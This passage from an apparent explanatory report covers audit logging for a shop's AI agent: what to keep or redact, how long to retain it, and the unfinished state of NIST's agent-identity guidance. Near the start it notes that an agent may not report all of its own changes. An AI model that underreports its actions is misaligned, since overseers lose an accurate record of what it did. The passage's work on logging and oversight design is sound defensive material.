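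For the chat post, the program that sends the call should write the log entry, not the model, because an agent may not report everything it does. Rel(AI)Build links each requirement to the files that implement it, but only if the agent reports its own changes, a limitation Madatha acknowledges. A later comparison can reveal an unreported change, but only after the agent has made it.

### What to leave out of the log

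A full log of the checkout task contains the complaint, the order record and the chat message, so it is another copy of the customer's data. OpenAI's sample settings turn on the logging of user prompts, which may include anything a developer pasted. Keeping less protects the customer but makes some questions harder to answer:

| What the shop keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|
| Full prompts and results | Privacy, because everyone with access to the log can read the customer's data |
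| Text with names, addresses and secrets removed | Proof of exactly which details the agent disclosed |
| Metadata only: user, time, tool, channel, approval and message number | What Ana asked for and what the agent had read |
| Full records for a short period | Evidence about incidents that come to light later |

Redacting activity logs works best for data with a recognisable format, such as card numbers. It may miss an indirect description that could identify a customer, such as "the wedding order to the lighthouse". It can also remove the evidence a shop needs to tell a customer what its staff saw.

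Metadata is often useful in an investigation. An investigator can use the message number to find the text in the chat service, unless someone has deleted it, and the order number to see whose record the agent opened. Metadata is much less useful when the shop suspects prompt injection, because the investigator then needs the exact text that the agent read, and the ticket may have changed since.

Short log retention can prevent customers from fully investigating a data exposure. The exposure from the Asana bug may have lasted 34 days before Asana found it, in which case a customer with 30 days of logs could not have checked the first few days for another company's data.

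Studio collects usage data for each user by default and records content only with consent. This gives researchers control over their own prompts. It would work less well at the shop, because Ana could consent to logging her prompts, but the customer whose address appears in a tool result would have no say.

A reasonable compromise would be for the shop to keep metadata for a year and full content for a few weeks, and to allow access to the content only during an investigation. These periods are a matter of judgement and should reflect how long the shop usually takes to discover a problem. The shop could keep the relevant content longer once an investigation starts.

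The shop should also limit what it uses the logs for. OpenAI uses its Codex logs to investigate alerts, and also to study which tools its staff adopt and how often the sandbox blocks them. Counts are enough for those studies, so the people doing them don't need the prompts or the orders. An AI agent that triages alerts needs more, but it then reads the same customer data and text from strangers as the coding agent did, so it should have few permissions of its own.

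### The status of NIST's guidance

NIST has not finished its guidance on agent identity and authorization. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began by proposing a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards to software agents. It set out the proposal in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a concept paper. The NCCoE published the initial public draft on 5 February, with comments due by 2 April. NIST (2026) asked for views on identification, authorization, auditing, non-repudiation and protection against prompt injection.

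The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where SI stands for "super intelligence", still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre had released a summary of the responses but had not yet drafted a project description. It was accepting feedback continuously and still using it to decide whether a demonstration was the best approach.

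In the meantime, NIST's August blog post recommends that organisations build on established standards such as OAuth and use short-lived tokens that have narrow permissions and work only for the intended service. Among newer specifications, it points to Rich Authorization Requests, which allow more detailed permissions than ordinary scopes, and Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry information about the original authorization from one system to the next. Transaction Tokens could help with the broken chain at the shop if the chat service and every system before it supported them.

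*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second blog post in the series, followed on 27 October. Neither post is a standard. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, but they cover tokens in general, so a vendor that follows them has not necessarily met a NIST standard for agent identity.
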